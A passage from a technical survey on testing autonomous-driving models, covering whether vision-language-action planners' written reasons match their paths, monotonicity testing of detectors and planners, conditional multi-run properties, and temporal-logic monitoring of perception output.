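Two of the edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision. One inserted the decision from another scene, one used a template to negate the original decision, and one had a language model rewrite it, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras to measure how far each model's path moves without a view of the road. The table gives the average change in the path,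 in metres. For the five text edits, the change caused by the paraphrase has been subtracted.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
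| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, a rewritten decision moved the path no farther than a paraphrase did. This does not quite prove that the meaning had no effect, because subtracting one distance from the other ignores direction. A paraphrase that moves the path 0.3 metres to the left and a rewrite that moves it 0.3 metres to the right give a difference of zero.

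Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Deleting its reason had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it, while all three changes of decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. The model can apparently drive much the same without a written reason, but a contradictory one can still change its path. *CausalDriveBench* found that contradictory reasons had no influence on Alpamayo 1.5, but it tested them in only one scene, so the result from 349 events is stronger evidence.

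According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, which included reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more strongly to all three changes of decision, which suggests that this training strengthened the link between text and path.

### How large a response should be

The strongest edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 19.46% as much as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's reasons and driving are weakly coupled. But blanking every camera is a drastic change, so a fifth of its effect may still be large. At the end of the path, the rewritten decision moved the vehicle's position 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did. A sideways shift of that size could put a car partly in the next lane, while a shift along the road might only mean braking slightly earlier.

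The percentage also depends on how much a model uses its cameras. If blanking the camera images moved a path by only 0.2 metres, a text effect of 0.1 metres would count as 50%, although both responses would be tiny. This is a realistic possibility, because blank images made little difference in earlier tests of the camera-based planner VAD. Reports should therefore give the distances as well as the percentages.

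A larger response is not necessarily safer, as Manalu and colleagues say. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the tester changes the model's text from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear". A model that follows the edited text drives at the pedestrian, whereas one that relies on its cameras stops. The second model's text explains its driving less well, but the model drives better. A tester checking explanations may require the path to follow the text, but one checking safety should require the model to respond to the pedestrian.

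### Removing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues therefore also edited the images. They found the object that the model had given as its reason, marked it in every camera view and frame, and used an image-editing model to replace it with plausible background. The editor also removes shadows and reflections, which could reveal the missing object. Five people rated the results 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and quality of removal, and the team discarded scenes with visible traces of the object. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

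The models then wrote a new reason and planned a new path. None of the new reasons cited the removed object, so the text passed this test of required sensitivity. The paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the removal, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

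The study shows that such mismatches occur, but it gives no count of them and no figures for how far the paths moved. An unchanged path can also be correct. The record of the vehicle's recent motion was unchanged, so if the vehicle had already begun to move around the truck, the input still included that movement. There may also have been another reason for the same manoeuvre. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian at a red light should remain stopped when the pedestrian disappears.

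### Stated direction and final position

The last test compared each model's unedited reason with its own path. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which the reason specified a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo 1.5 matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

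On DriveLM, AutoVLA's median lateral endpoint differed by 7.06 metres between cases where its stated direction was left and cases where it was right. For Alpamayo 1.5, the difference was 0.01 metres.

The side on which a path ends is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre because it also depends on the shape of the road. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane for 60 metres ends up about 60² / (2 × 500) = 3.6 metres to the left of its original heading. If it nudges one metre to the right around a parked truck, it still ends 2.6 metres to the left, and the test records a contradiction. A car that passes the truck and returns to the middle of its lane may also end with no sideways displacement.

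Manalu and colleagues describe no control for road curvature. This probably affects Alpamayo more than AutoVLA, since the published examples of Alpamayo's reasons include nudges within a lane, while a gap of 7 metres suggests that many of AutoVLA's manoeuvres were full turns. The 46% is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts its own reasons in more than half of such scenes. A fairer test would measure the path's position relative to the centre of the lane at the moment of the manoeuvre. Another option is to change "left" to "right" in the same scene, which keeps the road's curve the same in both runs, and check whether the path shifts to the right.

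The decision in AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but changing that decision had little effect on the path, so their high agreement does not show that the text controls the path. The two probably agreed because both depend on the same inputs, including a driving instruction such as "turn left".

### Why "must change" is a weak requirement

A test that only requires the output to change is easy to pass. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and a tester inserts a pedestrian in its lane, 30 metres ahead. A model that responds by planning to speed up would pass, because its output has changed.

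Requiring the planned speed to fall rules out that response, but still allows the car to brake too gently. If the car decelerates at 0.5 m/s², its speed on reaching the pedestrian is √(12² − 2 × 0.5 × 30), or about 10.7 m/s. To stop within 30 metres, it must decelerate at 12² / (2 × 30) = 2.4 m/s² or more. Requiring a minimum deceleration would distinguish the two plans.

Random variation in a model's output makes the weak requirement even easier to satisfy. It can cause false failures in an invariance test and false passes in a sensitivity test. If two runs on the same scene typically differ by 0.4 metres, a change of 0.3 metres after inserting a pedestrian is no evidence that the model responded to the pedestrian. The minimum change δ, like the tolerance ε, has to allow for this variation.

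The output can also change in the wrong direction. In the *CausalAgents* (2022) tests, deleting the road users that the recorded driver had been responding to brought the best forecast closer to the recorded path in a significant fraction of scenes.

Specifying how much the output should change requires some knowledge of the right answer, which a simulator can provide. Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds in which the true effect of removing a pedestrian is known. The prediction model AutoBots usually underestimated that effect, especially for pedestrians who influenced the target only through someone else. A model whose forecast moves 0.2 metres when the true effect is 0.8 metres responds to the removal, but far too little.

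This comparison still leaves out direction, because it uses only the lengths of the two changes. If the simulated pedestrian moves 0.8 metres to the left and the forecast moves 0.8 metres to the right, the measured error is zero.

Comparing the new path with a reference path checks both the size and direction of the change. *CausalDriveBench* did this with prompts that described a change to a scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for the vehicle's new path. A language-model agent drew up the reference paths, and automatic checks removed those that hit something or left the road. UniDrive-VLA, the most accurate model on unaltered scenes, had an average error of 0.68 metres on those scenes and 2.90 metres when the prompt described a change that had yet to happen. Some models barely altered their paths, while others swerved wildly or stopped by default. A test that required only a change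 would have caught only the first of these failures.

However, the images still showed the original scene, so a model that kept to its original path may have given more weight to the images than to the prompt. The reference is also only one of several reasonable responses, so distance from it has the same weakness as distance from a recorded path. A tester needs to know much less to specify only the direction of a change. If she inserts a pedestrian ahead of the vehicle, she may not know the best speed, but she knows that the vehicle should not speed up.

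## Outputs that should move in only one direction

The rule that a vehicle should not speed up when a pedestrian appears ahead is a monotonic property. Testing such a property requires no labels or reference path, but the tester must be able to order the inputs.

### Weak and strong monotonicity

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define two versions of the property. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and x′ = (x′₁, …, x′ₙ) be two inputs to a model M. The model is weakly monotonic in feature i if, for every such pair,

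xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i imply M(x) ≤ M(x′).

A pair that meets the conditions but has M(x) > M(x′) is a counterexample. If the output should fall as the feature rises, as confidence should fall with distance, a counterexample has M(x) < M(x′) instead.

Strong monotonicity drops the condition that the other features stay the same, which makes it useless for driving. If two inputs have the same value of feature i, it requires both M(x) ≤ M(x′) and M(x′) ≤ M(x), so the outputs must be equal. A planner strongly monotonic in the gap ahead would choose its speed from that gap alone, whatever the weather or the speed limit. "Monotonicity" usually means the weak version.

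A monotonic property allows equal outputs, so a car that has already stopped passes the test when the hazard grows. A model with a constant output also passes, so a monotonic property, like an invariance property, needs to be paired with a requirement that the output change for some inputs.

A model trained on monotonic data may not be monotonic. In Sharma and Wehrheim's example, a bank has records of five customers, and those with longer contracts never received smaller loans. A decision tree that fits all five records still assigns a "high" loan to someone with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, but a "medium" loan if the contract length is 10.

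### A dip in a detector's confidence

Suppose a tester places the same pedestrian at four distances and records a detector's confidence at each. The last column lists the same four values in monotonic order.

| Distance (metres) | Recorded confidence | Monotonic order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The recorded confidence rises by 0.38 between 40 and 50 metres, which is a violation. This violation cannot be detected from the mean, the minimum, the variance or any other summary that ignores distance.

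With a confidence threshold of 0.5, an approaching car's detector reports the pedestrian at 50 metres, misses her at 40 and reports her again at 30. If confidence changes linearly between the measured points, the detector misses her from 42.4 to 38.1 metres. At 10 m/s, that gap lasts 0.43 seconds, or about four frames at ten frames a second.

The violation does not show which value is wrong. The detector may be underconfident at 40 metres, or overconfident at 50 because of a signpost behind the pedestrian. A second detector with a confidence of 0.35 at 50 metres would pass, although it would be worse at that distance.

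A test that allows a small tolerance should compare every pair of distances, not just neighbouring ones. With a tolerance of 0.05, confidence could rise by 0.04 at each of ten steps, or 0.40 in total, and every neighbouring pair would still pass.

### Putting scenes in order

The tester has to construct a feature for the amount of fog by choosing a scale and a procedure that produces the same scene at each level. A camera image has no single value for fog comparable to the income column in a bank's table.

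The usual formula for fog gives each pixel the colour

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the pixel's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, β is the fog's density and d is the distance to the surface in that pixel. Adding fog of density β₁ and then β₂ gives the same image as adding β₁ + β₂ at once. The tester can therefore make each foggier image from the clearer one before it, so it contains no information that the clearer one lacked. Photographs from two foggy mornings do not have this relationship, because the light and traffic differ and more drivers may have switched on their headlights.

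The percentage of a pedestrian that is hidden is a poor scale for occlusion, because hiding the lower 40% leaves the head and shoulders in view, while hiding the upper 30% removes them. A better scale is a series of masks in which each covers everything the previous one did and a little more. Two masks have no order if neither contains the other, so the property does not apply to them. Testers can also order lists of detected objects by whether one contains the other, as in the lidar tests that required a model to keep every object it had found before.

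*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that dense traffic can also be slow, which reduces the risk, so it orders driving scenes by what the vehicle can safely do rather than by traffic density. One scene is at least as hard as another if every plan that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. At a junction, the scene gets harder if the crossing vehicle is nearer or faster, or if the car ahead on the far side is nearer or slower.

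### Counterexamples to the property itself

A plausible property can be false even when the ordering is sound. For example, the property that a nearer pedestrian never gets a lower confidence fails at very short range. A level camera 1.4 metres above the road, with a vertical field of view of 40 degrees, cannot see the feet of a pedestrian less than 3.9 metres away. At 1 metre, the image contains only the top 39% of someone 1.7 metres tall, and lower confidence may be reasonable. The tester could limit the property to distances from 4 to 50 metres and check separately that the vehicle detects people right in front of it.

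Moving the pedestrian also changes what is behind her. If the dip at 40 metres occurs against a hedge but not against a plain wall, distance alone is not the cause. The tester should repeat the series against several backgrounds.

The property "denser fog never raises confidence" can fail too. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away, in front of a cluttered shop window 60 metres away. In fog with an extinction coefficient β of 0.03 per metre, she keeps e^(−0.6), or 55%, of her contrast, while the window keeps only 17%. She may therefore stand out better than in clear air, and the detector's confidence may rise. A tester could require a plain background, or instead test the planned speed, which should not rise as the fog thickens.

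The property "a nearer vehicle never raises the planned speed" fails at junctions. Suppose the autonomous vehicle is 30 metres from a junction, travelling at 10 m/s, and another vehicle is approaching from the side at 15 m/s. The two should cross at least one second apart.

| Other vehicle's distance from the junction | Its arrival time | A sensible plan for the autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
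| 70 metres | 4.7 seconds | Keep its speed and cross first, after 3.0 seconds |
| 55 metres | 3.7 seconds | Accelerate at 2 m/s² and cross first, after 2.4 seconds |
| 40 metres | 2.7 seconds | Slow down and cross second |
| 15 metres | 1.0 second | Keep its speed and cross second, after 3.0 seconds |

Slowing down would also be safe at 55 metres, but speeding up is not an error. A car that speeds up also needs room to stop beyond the junction. It reaches the junction at √(10² + 2 × 2 × 30) = 14.8 m/s, so if it can brake at 5 m/s², any queue must be at least 22 metres past the junction.

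The tester can apply this property only to an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, which the vehicle cannot avoid by speeding up. For junctions, she can check whether the vehicle gets through safely instead of checking its speed. A vehicle that handles a hard case should also handle every easier one, and Li and colleagues call an autopilot that does so "rational".

The ordering of junction cases also has an exception. Keeping a steady speed is safe when the other vehicle is 15 metres from the junction, but when it is 45 metres away, both vehicles reach the junction after three seconds. A plan to cross second can therefore be safe in the supposedly harder case and cause a crash in the easier one. Li and colleagues avoid this by considering only two plans, crossing first and stopping before the junction.

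One study tested eight open autopilots in merging, lane changes and two kinds of junction. Five of them passed a hard case but failed an easier one: all four end-to-end systems and one of the four modular systems, Baidu's Apollo. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in the scenarios where they occurred. Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of merging cases. If an autopilot's behaviour varies between runs, chance alone can produce this pattern, so a tester should repeat both cases before attributing the failure to the autopilot's logic.

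### Hazards inserted into camera images

The simplest ordering has two levels: a scene without a hazard and the same scene with one. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from images, while Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) inserted them in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They took 66 scenes recorded in Germany and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Each hazard had to be plausible given the vehicle's last two seconds of motion, and had to call for a clear change in both the driving model's written reason and its path.

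The test covered Alpamayo 1.5 and three planners that Foutter and colleagues had trained from a common starting point with different rewards. The first reward used only displacement error. The second added a language model's comparison of the written reasons with expert ones, and the third added a score from Pinocchio, a model that checks whether the scene description, reason, stated action and path are consistent. Gemini then judged whether each reason and each path was an appropriate response to the hazard. The last column counts only cases in which the model recognised the hazard and therefore responded to it in its path.

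| Planner | Appropriate reason | Appropriate path | Path responded for the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with comparison of reasons | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on displacement error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper reports a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo on the last measure, but the counts are small, five scenes against three. The difference in appropriate paths, 21 scenes against 10, is less likely to be due to chance.

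Gemini inserted the hazards, judged the responses and supplied Pinocchio's training labels. The planner trained with Pinocchio may therefore have learned partly to produce responses that Gemini rates highly. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as directional evidence under unusual conditions, not a measure of driving ability. They tested the models only in open loop.

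Whether a path is "appropriate" depends on more than whether it is slower, since the vehicle may need to swerve instead or brake harder. A simpler test on the same scenes would need no judge. A tester could run each model on the original and edited scenes with the same random noise and record a violation whenever the hazard raises the planned speed by more than a set tolerance. The test should cover only hazards that the vehicle cannot avoid by speeding up.

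In one published example with an inserted cyclist, the planner trained on displacement error generated a statement that it should slow down but increased its speed, which would fail the monotonic test. Alpamayo generated a statement that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. It would pass the test as long as its speed did not rise, even if its response was inadequate.

### Searching for counterexamples

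A tester can check four distances by hand, but a dip may appear only for certain pedestrians in certain light. The simplest way to search for such dips is random sampling. The tester picks a random input and raises only the chosen feature, so every pair of inputs meets the conditions of the property.

Suppose a detector's output dips between 38 and 42 metres, and a tester picks two distances at random between 20 and 60 metres. The tester finds the dip if the nearer distance falls inside it and the farther one lies beyond it. The probability of this is 2 × (4 / 40) × (18 / 40) = 9%. If the dip occurs in only one scene in 1,000, the tester needs about 11,000 pairs on average to find a counterexample.

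Sharma and Wehrheim propose a more directed search that uses a stand-in model whose inner workings are open to inspection:

1. Run the model under test on random inputs and record its outputs.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those outputs.
3. Translate the tree and the property into logical formulas, and use a solver to find two inputs for which the tree violates the property.
4. Run the model under test on those two inputs.
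5. If the model violates the property too, save the pair as a counterexample and search for similar ones. If not, add the pair and the model's real outputs to the training data, retrain the tree and repeat.

The solver can examine the whole tree, including combinations of features that random sampling would rarely produce. In tests on 90 models trained on standard benchmark data, it could find violations more effectively and efficiently than random methods. If the solver finds nothing, it has proved only that the tree is monotonic, and the model may still have a dip that the tree did not reproduce.

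*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir et al., 2021) extends the method to other properties. The tester writes assumptions about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs, and the stand-in can be a decision tree or a small neural network. For the pedestrian, the tester would assume that x has a shorter distance than y and that their other features are equal, and assert that the confidence for x is at least as high as for y. The method does not cover random outputs, so the tester would have to fix the noise for a model such as Alpamayo.

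MLCheck's evaluation covers fairness, knowledge graphs and security, but not driving. A decision tree would be a poor stand-in for a detector that receives millions of pixel values. A tester could instead train the tree on a simulator's settings, such as distance, fog density and coat colour, and use the simulator to turn each counterexample into an image. The result would then depend on how realistic the images are.

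### The cost of a proof

A solver can check a small network directly, without the stand-in. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) examines how hard this is for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete, and so is certifying robustness, which means proving that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the answer. A counterexample to either property is quick to verify, but every known general method of proving that none exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

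Wurm's proof turns a hard problem in logic into a question about monotonicity. For any formula in a standard form, he constructs a network g(z) whose output is 0 everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 if some assignment does. He then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is always 0, M is always 0 and therefore monotonic in t. If g(z) = 1 for some z, then M falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1, which is a violation. A program that could always check monotonicity quickly could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution.

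Wurm notes that the result for ReLU networks was already known from work on rules extracted from networks. The result means that existing robustness tools can also check monotonicity, with the same limits on network size. It describes the worst case, so some networks may be easy to check. It also applies to a single input number, such as speed. Fog changes every pixel at once, so a proof about fog would need to include the formula that produces the fog in the image.

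### Models that are monotonic by construction

Designers can avoid the search by choosing a model that cannot violate the property. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, a study of credit-risk scoring, reviews several designs:

- A network with no negative weights and only non-decreasing activation functions. If an input rises, no sum inside the network can fall, so the output cannot fall either.
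- A min-max network, which takes the largest of several minimums of linear functions and restricts the signs of their weights.
- A lattice, which interpolates between the entries of a learned table and keeps those entries in order.
- A network that outputs only positive slopes, which the model then integrates to obtain a rising function.

A training penalty for violations is easier to add to an existing model, but Tan warns that it does not guarantee monotonicity and that the remaining violations are hard to audit. Even classifiers designed to be monotonic need testing, since Sharma and colleagues report that earlier tests found non-monotonic predictions in some of them.

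These designs suit inputs such as speed and distance, but not raw images, because a brighter pixel does not mean a greater or smaller hazard. A developer could use such a design to choose the speed after a perception model has estimated the distance, but the whole system would be monotonic only if the estimate rose with the true distance. Suppose the perception model estimates 48 metres for a pedestrian 40 metres away, and 44 metres for one 50 metres away. A monotonic speed rule would then allow a higher speed for the nearer pedestrian.

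### Covering a range of speeds with a few tests

A proven monotonic property can replace a large number of tests. Li and colleagues write VB(v, x) for a vehicle's speed after braking from speed v over a distance x. If VB never falls as v rises, a vehicle that can stop from 20 m/s before an obstacle can also stop from every lower speed, so one test at 20 m/s covers them all. With a constant deceleration b, VB(v, x) is √(v² − 2bx), or zero once the vehicle has stopped, and this never falls as v rises.

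Checking whether a vehicle can safely cross a junction before another vehicle takes two tests for each range of starting speeds. One test uses the slowest speed, at which the vehicle takes longest to reach the junction, and the other uses the fastest, at which it needs the most room to stop beyond it. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example starts at between 8 and 10 m/s. Starting at 8 m/s, it reaches the junction after 2.8 seconds, so with a one-second margin the other vehicle must be at least 57 metres away. Starting at 10 m/s, it needs 22 metres to stop on the far side. If both distances are available, a safe plan exists for every speed in between. The limits are slightly too strict for most of those speeds, and narrower ranges make them more exact.

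An autopilot may not choose a safe plan even when one exists. It must also be rational, and its behaviour from a given state should not depend on how it got there. Li and colleagues found that seven of the eight autopilots failed this second condition when braking, and all eight did when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 m/s and crossed safely ahead of another vehicle. When the researchers restarted the test from a point on that run where the autopilot was travelling at 6.3 m/s, it accelerated less and collided.

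Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. If it slows from 30 to 27.5 m/s in less than 26.0 metres, which requires an average deceleration above about 2.8 m/s², its total braking distance is longer from 27.5 m/s than from 30 m/s. Braking distance would then not always increase with speed, and a successful test at 30 m/s would not show that Apollo can also stop in time from 27.5 m/s.

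A learned perception model can invalidate the argument even if the brakes are monotonic. Suppose a car has an emergency brake that responds only to pedestrians the detector currently reports, and the detector has the dip described earlier. The brake triggers when the distance to the pedestrian equals the stopping distance at a deceleration of 5 m/s² plus 1 metre, or immediately if she is already closer, and stays on until the car stops.

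At 22 m/s, the stopping distance is 48.4 metres, so the brake triggers at 49.4 metres and the car stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian. A car starting at 20 m/s hits her, although by the boundary argument every speed below 22 m/s should be safe. The brake should trigger at 41 metres, but the detector does not report the pedestrian between 42.4 and 38.1 metres, so the car starts braking 2.9 metres late and hits her at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 38.1) = 4.4 m/s. Only starting speeds from about 19.5 to 20.3 m/s lead to a collision, so tests at 19 and 21 m/s would both pass.

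If the tester had sampled the detector only at 20, 30 and 50 metres, she would have seen confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.79 and found no violation. A larger sample helps but can't rule out violations. After 1,000 random pairs without one, she can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 0.3% for pairs chosen in the same way. The boundary argument holds only if the rate is zero, because it skips every speed between the tests. She can still use it for the brakes, where a formula supports it, but she has to test the detector separately at closely spaced distances and limit her claims to the conditions she tried.

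## Requirements that apply only under a condition

A planner whose speed never rises as the gap ahead closes may still drive through a red light. Many traffic rules impose a duty only in certain circumstances, such as when a light is red or a pedestrian is on a crossing. To write such a duty as a conditional property, let φ be the condition on the input and ψ the requirement on the output. For a single run of a model M, the property is

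φ(x) → ψ(x, M(x)) for every x in X,

where the arrow means "implies". For the red light, φ is "the light ahead is red" and ψ is "the planned path ends before the stop line". Over k runs, the form becomes

φ(x₁, …, xₖ) → ψ(x₁, …, xₖ, M(x₁), …, M(xₖ)).

The second form includes the metamorphic relations of earlier sections. In a monotonic test, for example, φ requires two scenes that differ only in the distance to a stopped car, and ψ requires the planned speed to be no higher in the scene where the stopped car is nearer.

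### Preconditions and postconditions

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduced NOMOS, a language for writing such properties. A NOMOS specification has three parts: a precondition that restricts the inputs, a short program that runs the model as many times as the property needs, and a postcondition that gives the required relation between the inputs and outputs. NOMOS turns the specification into a test program that generates inputs, discards any that fail the precondition, and saves those that violate the postcondition.

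One of their examples concerns a model that reads handwritten digits:

1. Take an image x₁ with a known label v, such as 7.
2. Make a blurred copy, x₂.
3. Run the model on both images, which gives the answers d₁ and d₂.
4. Require that if d₂ = v, then d₁ = v.

If the model reads the blurred digit correctly, it must also read the sharp one correctly. This requirement is weaker than invariance because the model may misread the blurred digit without violating it. A similar property for driving requires a detector that finds a cyclist through a dirty lens to also find the cyclist through a clean one. The condition in step 4 depends on one of the model's outputs, so a tester has to run the model to check it.

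Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets, which covered criminal records, credit, digits, spoken commands, hotel reviews, a simulated moon landing and a simulated walking robot. None of the models was built for driving. They ran 5,000 tests for each property and found violations of 26. The digit model was 98% accurate but produced 15.6 distinct violations of the blurring property on average.

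The moon-landing example shows how to write a property for a system with random behaviour. The effect of the lander's engines varies, so the property covers 20 runs, ten from one starting position and ten from an easier one with lower ground. The lander should succeed at least as often from the easier start. Each run from one start is paired with a run from the other that uses the same random numbers.

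The number of violations depended heavily on where the search began. Christakis and colleagues found 124.5 distinct violations on average when they lowered the ground from a starting position and 3,334.5 when they raised it, although both tests apply the same requirement to an easier and a harder landing.

### Vacuous passes

An implication is true whenever its condition is false. A tester who checks whether a vehicle stops at red lights in 10,000 motorway scenes will find no violations, but will learn nothing about how it behaves at red lights. The property passes vacuously because no scene contains one.

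Even when the condition arises in a few scenes, the scenes without it can hide the failures. Suppose a tester checks two planners on different sets of recordings.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes tested | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Scenes with a red light | 40 | 500 |
| Violations | 6 | 10 |
| Violations as a share of all scenes | 0.06% | 1% |
| Violations as a share of red-light scenes | 15% | 2% |

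Planner A ran the red light in 15% of the scenes that had one, but dividing by all scenes makes its violation rate look much lower. The violation rate of a conditional property should therefore count only the cases in which the condition held, and a report should state how many such cases there were. If Planner A had passed all 40 red-light scenes, the tester could be 95% confident only that its violation rate on similar scenes was below about 7%.

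In closed-loop testing, the vehicle's driving affects how often the condition arises. For example, a simulated car that stalls at the start of its route does not violate the requirement to stop at red lights, because it never reaches one.

The tester should also use a source other than the model under test to decide whether the condition holds. If the perception model's output determines which lights count as red, the test excludes every red light that the model misses, and those are the cases that matter most. The exception is a condition about the model's own text, as in the earlier test of whether a path goes to the side given in the written reason.

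NOMOS avoids some vacuous passes by generating inputs until 5,000 satisfy the precondition. But the blurring condition is part of the postcondition, so a test passes whenever the model misreads the blurred digit. If the blur were so strong that the model misread every digit, all 5,000 tests would pass. The 15.6 violations are about 0.3% of all tests, but a larger share of the tests in which the model read the blurred digit correctly.

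A property can also pass trivially when its condition does arise. The models for criminal records and credit never violated six of their properties, but Christakis and colleagues found that for four of these, the inputs concerned almost never affected the output. A test that requires the output to respond to those inputs would reveal this, but counting how often the condition arises would not.

Tests over several runs are slow when each run takes a large model several seconds. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LaZ, a tool that saves time by skipping runs that can no longer change the verdict. Suppose the lander has succeeded six times from the harder start and twice from the easier one, with three easier landings left to simulate. Even if all three succeed, the easier start will have only five successes, so the test has already failed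 and LaZ stops. LaZ found the same number of violations as NOMOS while running tests a median of 33% faster, and up to 60% faster.

For the digit model, LaZ skipped 46.8% of the runs, so about 94% of the tests needed one run instead of two. If the model reads the sharp image correctly, the property holds however it reads the blurred one, so the blurred run can be skipped. But then the tester doesn't learn whether the test met the condition that the model reads the blurred image correctly. To count the tests that meet it, the tester can always run the blurred image first and skip the sharp one only when the model misreads the blurred one.

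### Conditions that last over several frames

Many requirements for perception concern a sequence of frames. If the model detects a cyclist with high confidence, it should not miss the cyclist in the next frame or classify them as a pedestrian. Average precision scores each frame separately, so it gives the same result whether a detector misses one object for ten frames in a row or ten objects for one frame each.

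Dokhanchi, Ben Amor and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*, proposed a language for such requirements, timed quality temporal logic (TQTL). A temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. TQTL can also refer to individual objects, their classes and the model's confidence in them, and it can store the time of one frame for comparison with later ones. A formula in this style, with the notation slightly simplified, is

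always, for every object o at frame t: [class(o, t) = cyclist and conf(o, t) > 0.7] → for every frame t′ from t to t + 5: [class(o, t′) = cyclist and conf(o, t′) > 0.6].

If the model reports an object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 in any frame, it must keep reporting that object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 for the next five frames. The second threshold is lower so that small variations in confidence do not count as violations.

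Suppose a detector gives the following output for one cyclist.

| Frame | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.82 |
| 2 | Cyclist | 0.79 |
| 3 | Pedestrian | 0.64 |
| 4 | Cyclist | 0.75 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.77 |
| 6 | Cyclist | 0.80 |

The condition holds at frame 1, and the change of class at frame 3 violates the requirement. As with other properties, the violation does not show which output is wrong. A model that classified her as a pedestrian in every frame would pass.

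The "quality" in the logic's name is the margin by which an output meets or misses a requirement. If the model had kept the class "cyclist" at frame 3 but with confidence 0.55, it would have missed the threshold by 0.05. A tester can use these margins to find the worst frames in a long recording. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019) used TQTL to compare the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet and found that it gave useful information about their quality even without labels.

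The formula depends on knowing which detections belong to the same object. A tracker usually matches them, and it can make mistakes too. If it treats the pedestrian in frame 3 as a new object, cyclist o disappears, and a monitor that checks only the frames in which o is present would report no violation. It is safer to count an unexplained disappearance as a failure, or to match detections by position.

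Some disappearances can be explained, such as when a cyclist leaves the camera's view or passes behind a lorry. A requirement that allows for these exceptions must refer to positions and overlaps. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles Using Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds operators for this, so a tester can require a detected object to persist unless its box was at the edge of the image or behind a nearer object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also identify a part of their logic that can be checked against a recording in polynomial time.

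*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks TQTL formulas, including some with spatial operators, while the perception software runs. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to the CARLA driving simulator and monitored object detection and tracking algorithms. The same kind of check could continue after a vehicle's release.

A monitor in a moving vehicle has no access to future frames, so at frame 1 it can't determine whether the cyclist will persist until frame 6. It can instead check past frames and report a violation as soon as an object from the last five frames has vanished or changed class. It also has to process frames as fast as the camera produces them. With 30 objects in view, a property about single objects needs 30 checks per frame, one about pairs needs up to 900, and one about triples up to 27,000.

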